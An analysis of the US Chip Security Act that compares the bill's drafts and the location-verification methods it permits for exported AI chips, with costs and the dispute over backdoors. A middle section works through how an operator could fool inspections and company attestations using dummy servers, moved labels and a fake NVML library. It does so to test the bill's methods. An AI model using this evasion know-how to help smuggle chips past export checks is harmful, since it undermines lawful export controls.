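The first version of the bill was stricter about method. The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025), the House text from May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location verification mechanism on every exported AI chip. By July, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had extended the deadline to a year and added other methods.

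Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version from June 2026, asks for "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a product. It lists these methods, among others:

- **Inspection:** periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- **Company statement:** periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable.
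- **Timed signal:** the chip responds to a trusted landmark server, which uses the delay to check its location.

The bill calls the company statement an "attestation", but this is a legal declaration that requires no cryptographic key. A US company making one must show that it has continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The condition names only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign signatory would have to show.

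The June text leaves much of the detail to the Commerce Department. It sets no interval for the "periodic" checks and allows different methods for different regions and companies. The required techniques must be feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and the bill doesn't direct the department to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip. The department could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on US competitiveness, among other conditions.

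The final rule is due within a year of enactment. It may require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, once they have had a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. The department has two years from enactment to report on possible improvements, including how much it would cost to defeat them at scale. A compute verifier would want that analysis before the rule, but if the bill became law at the end of December 2026, companies would have a rule by the end of 2027 and the analysis might not arrive until the end of 2028.

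The bill has also narrowed. The marked-up draft of July 2025 lists "workload verification methods" among the subjects for the department to study, but the June 2026 version doesn't. The rule would concern where chips are and have little bearing on what they compute.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Senate later included the bill in its version of the annual defence package. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the final package, Eastland reports. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it hadn't by early December. Eastland's sources said the text had changed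 little, so the June version is a reasonable guide, although the final wording may differ.

### Dummy servers and hair dryers

The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a US export case in which defendants accused of smuggling allegedly prepared for inspections by setting up dummy servers at a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere. The article doesn't establish whether the display fooled an inspector, but the technique is cheap and would be a useful test for each method in the bill.

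Suppose the operator of the example cluster has sold 200 of its 1,024 H100s, and those GPUs are now in China. The operator has replaced the 25 servers that held them with dummies that carry the original labels.

An inspector who only counts servers and reads labels will find all 128, but one who connects a cable and requests signatures from a server's eight GPUs will immediately expose a dummy. Testing ten randomly chosen servers this way would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 25 dummies. The bill accepts "audits or inventories" without specifying the kind of check, so it could permit counting servers and reading labels, a check that someone can defeat with a hair dryer.

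A company statement is only as good as the information behind it. If a US company runs the cluster with its own staff, it may notice that 25 servers no longer do any work. But a distant head office might rely on an inventory from Fleet Intelligence, which collects no signatures from H100s. The operator could install an ordinary computer in each dummy server, with a false NVML library that reports eight H100s. **The inspector's count, the software inventory and the company's statement would then all agree on 1,024 GPUs, although 200 of them had gone.**

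A timed signal is harder to fake. The 200 GPUs in China are too far away to answer a landmark server near the site in time, and the dummies have labels but no keys to sign a reply. The verifier would see that 200 replies were missing, although for H100s it would need software other than Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA's current attestation software doesn't support the older A100, so for that chip the verifier might have to accept an unsigned reply, which any computer at the site could send.

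A GPU may stop replying because it has broken, not because it was smuggled. At the rate given earlier, the example cluster would have about 180 unexpected hardware failures a year. Not every failure is in a GPU, and most failed GPUs go back into service, but an operator could still blame breakdowns for many of the missing chips. Inspectors would have to ask for the broken GPUs or for records showing that the manufacturer had received them.

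| Method | Chips shipped to China | Relabelled or dummy hardware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection that reads labels | Detects missing servers, but not replaced ones | Fails | Doesn't detect it |
| Inspection that collects signatures over a cable | Detects them in the servers tested | Detects it | May detect it if the inspector also checks the measurements |
| Company statement based on unsigned software reports | Fails if the operator falsifies the reports | Fails | Fails |
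| Timed signal signed by the chip | Detects missing chips, but not the reason | Detects it | Location limit holds unless the key leaks |

If inspectors come once a year, a shell company can sell its chips the day after a visit and close long before the next one. If the chips had to send a signal every week, a missed signal would reveal the loss within about a week. The rule would also have to require a first signal soon after delivery, because otherwise there would be no missed signal to reveal GPUs that went straight from the port to China. These signals wouldn't recover the chips, but they would let the seller refuse the next order and give investigators a more recent trail.

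A signed signal would therefore reduce the need to trust the operator's software more than any other remote method in the bill. But the bill doesn't require one. **An operator could comply with the Act and still provide only self-reports, if the Commerce Department accepted company statements based on them.** Whether it does will depend largely on how it interprets "reliable verification".

### Is it feasible, and what would it cost?

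The Argentine news site Infobae reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 because it considered the requirements new, untested and possibly infeasible. In July 2025, the association had joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before any mandate.

Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, gives a different account. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical conversations, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. NVIDIA didn't confirm this, but by December 2025 it had privately demonstrated its own version of the feature. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

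The association has a stronger case if it means that nobody has run the system across hundreds of thousands of GPUs whose owners want to defeat it. Its feasibility objection is much weaker against the bill as a whole, because companies can clearly carry out inspections and sign statements, and so could comply without timed signals. The bill's sponsors have made compliance easier by accepting evidence that is easier to falsify.

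The public cost estimates for timed signals are low. IAPS put the firmware update at less than $1 million and thought it might take as little as six months. It estimated the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. If a site visit cost $20,000, the higher figure would pay for 625 visits. A verifier can learn more than location from a visit, but 625 visits a year wouldn't be enough to check every exported cluster weekly.

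In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded that the signal was also the cheapest of the three options, according to Infobae's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. This fits the IAPS figures. Neither source gives the cost of investigating a failed check, which could exceed the cost of the signal itself when a GPU is silent for innocent reasons.

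The government's own budget would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten extra full-time employees to write the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. Those duties don't include visiting data centres, so BIS would probably rely on companies for most of the checks.

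### The dispute over backdoors

NVIDIA has publicly objected on security grounds. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported that the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give someone hidden access to it. NVIDIA argued that attackers could exploit either one. China's internet regulator has asked the company whether location features could give the United States such access, which NVIDIA denies.

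The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Clipper had a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted communications, and in 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in its design.

The comparison with Clipper is weaker for a timed signal. Clipper depended on giving the authorities access to protected data. A GPU that answers a ping signs a random number with a key that stays in the chip, and doesn't need to reveal a customer's data or accept a command to shut down. But any new code that accepts messages from the internet can contain bugs, which could be serious if the code has access to the signing key. This is a reason to keep the code small and let outsiders inspect it.

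The June text of the Chip Security Act wouldn't require a kill switch, but it also doesn't clearly prevent the government from seeking one under another law. It provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. Supporters of the bill overstate its protection. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

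NVIDIA signs the firmware for its GPUs, so a foreign buyer who accepts a harmless location feature today also has to trust NVIDIA not to add something more intrusive in a future update. The buyer can refuse the update, but might then fail the location check. China's regulator regards NVIDIA as subject to US pressure, so a promise about the current firmware is unlikely to satisfy it.

Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This would be much closer to a kill switch than requiring chips to answer a ping, because a chip without a valid licence could not connect.
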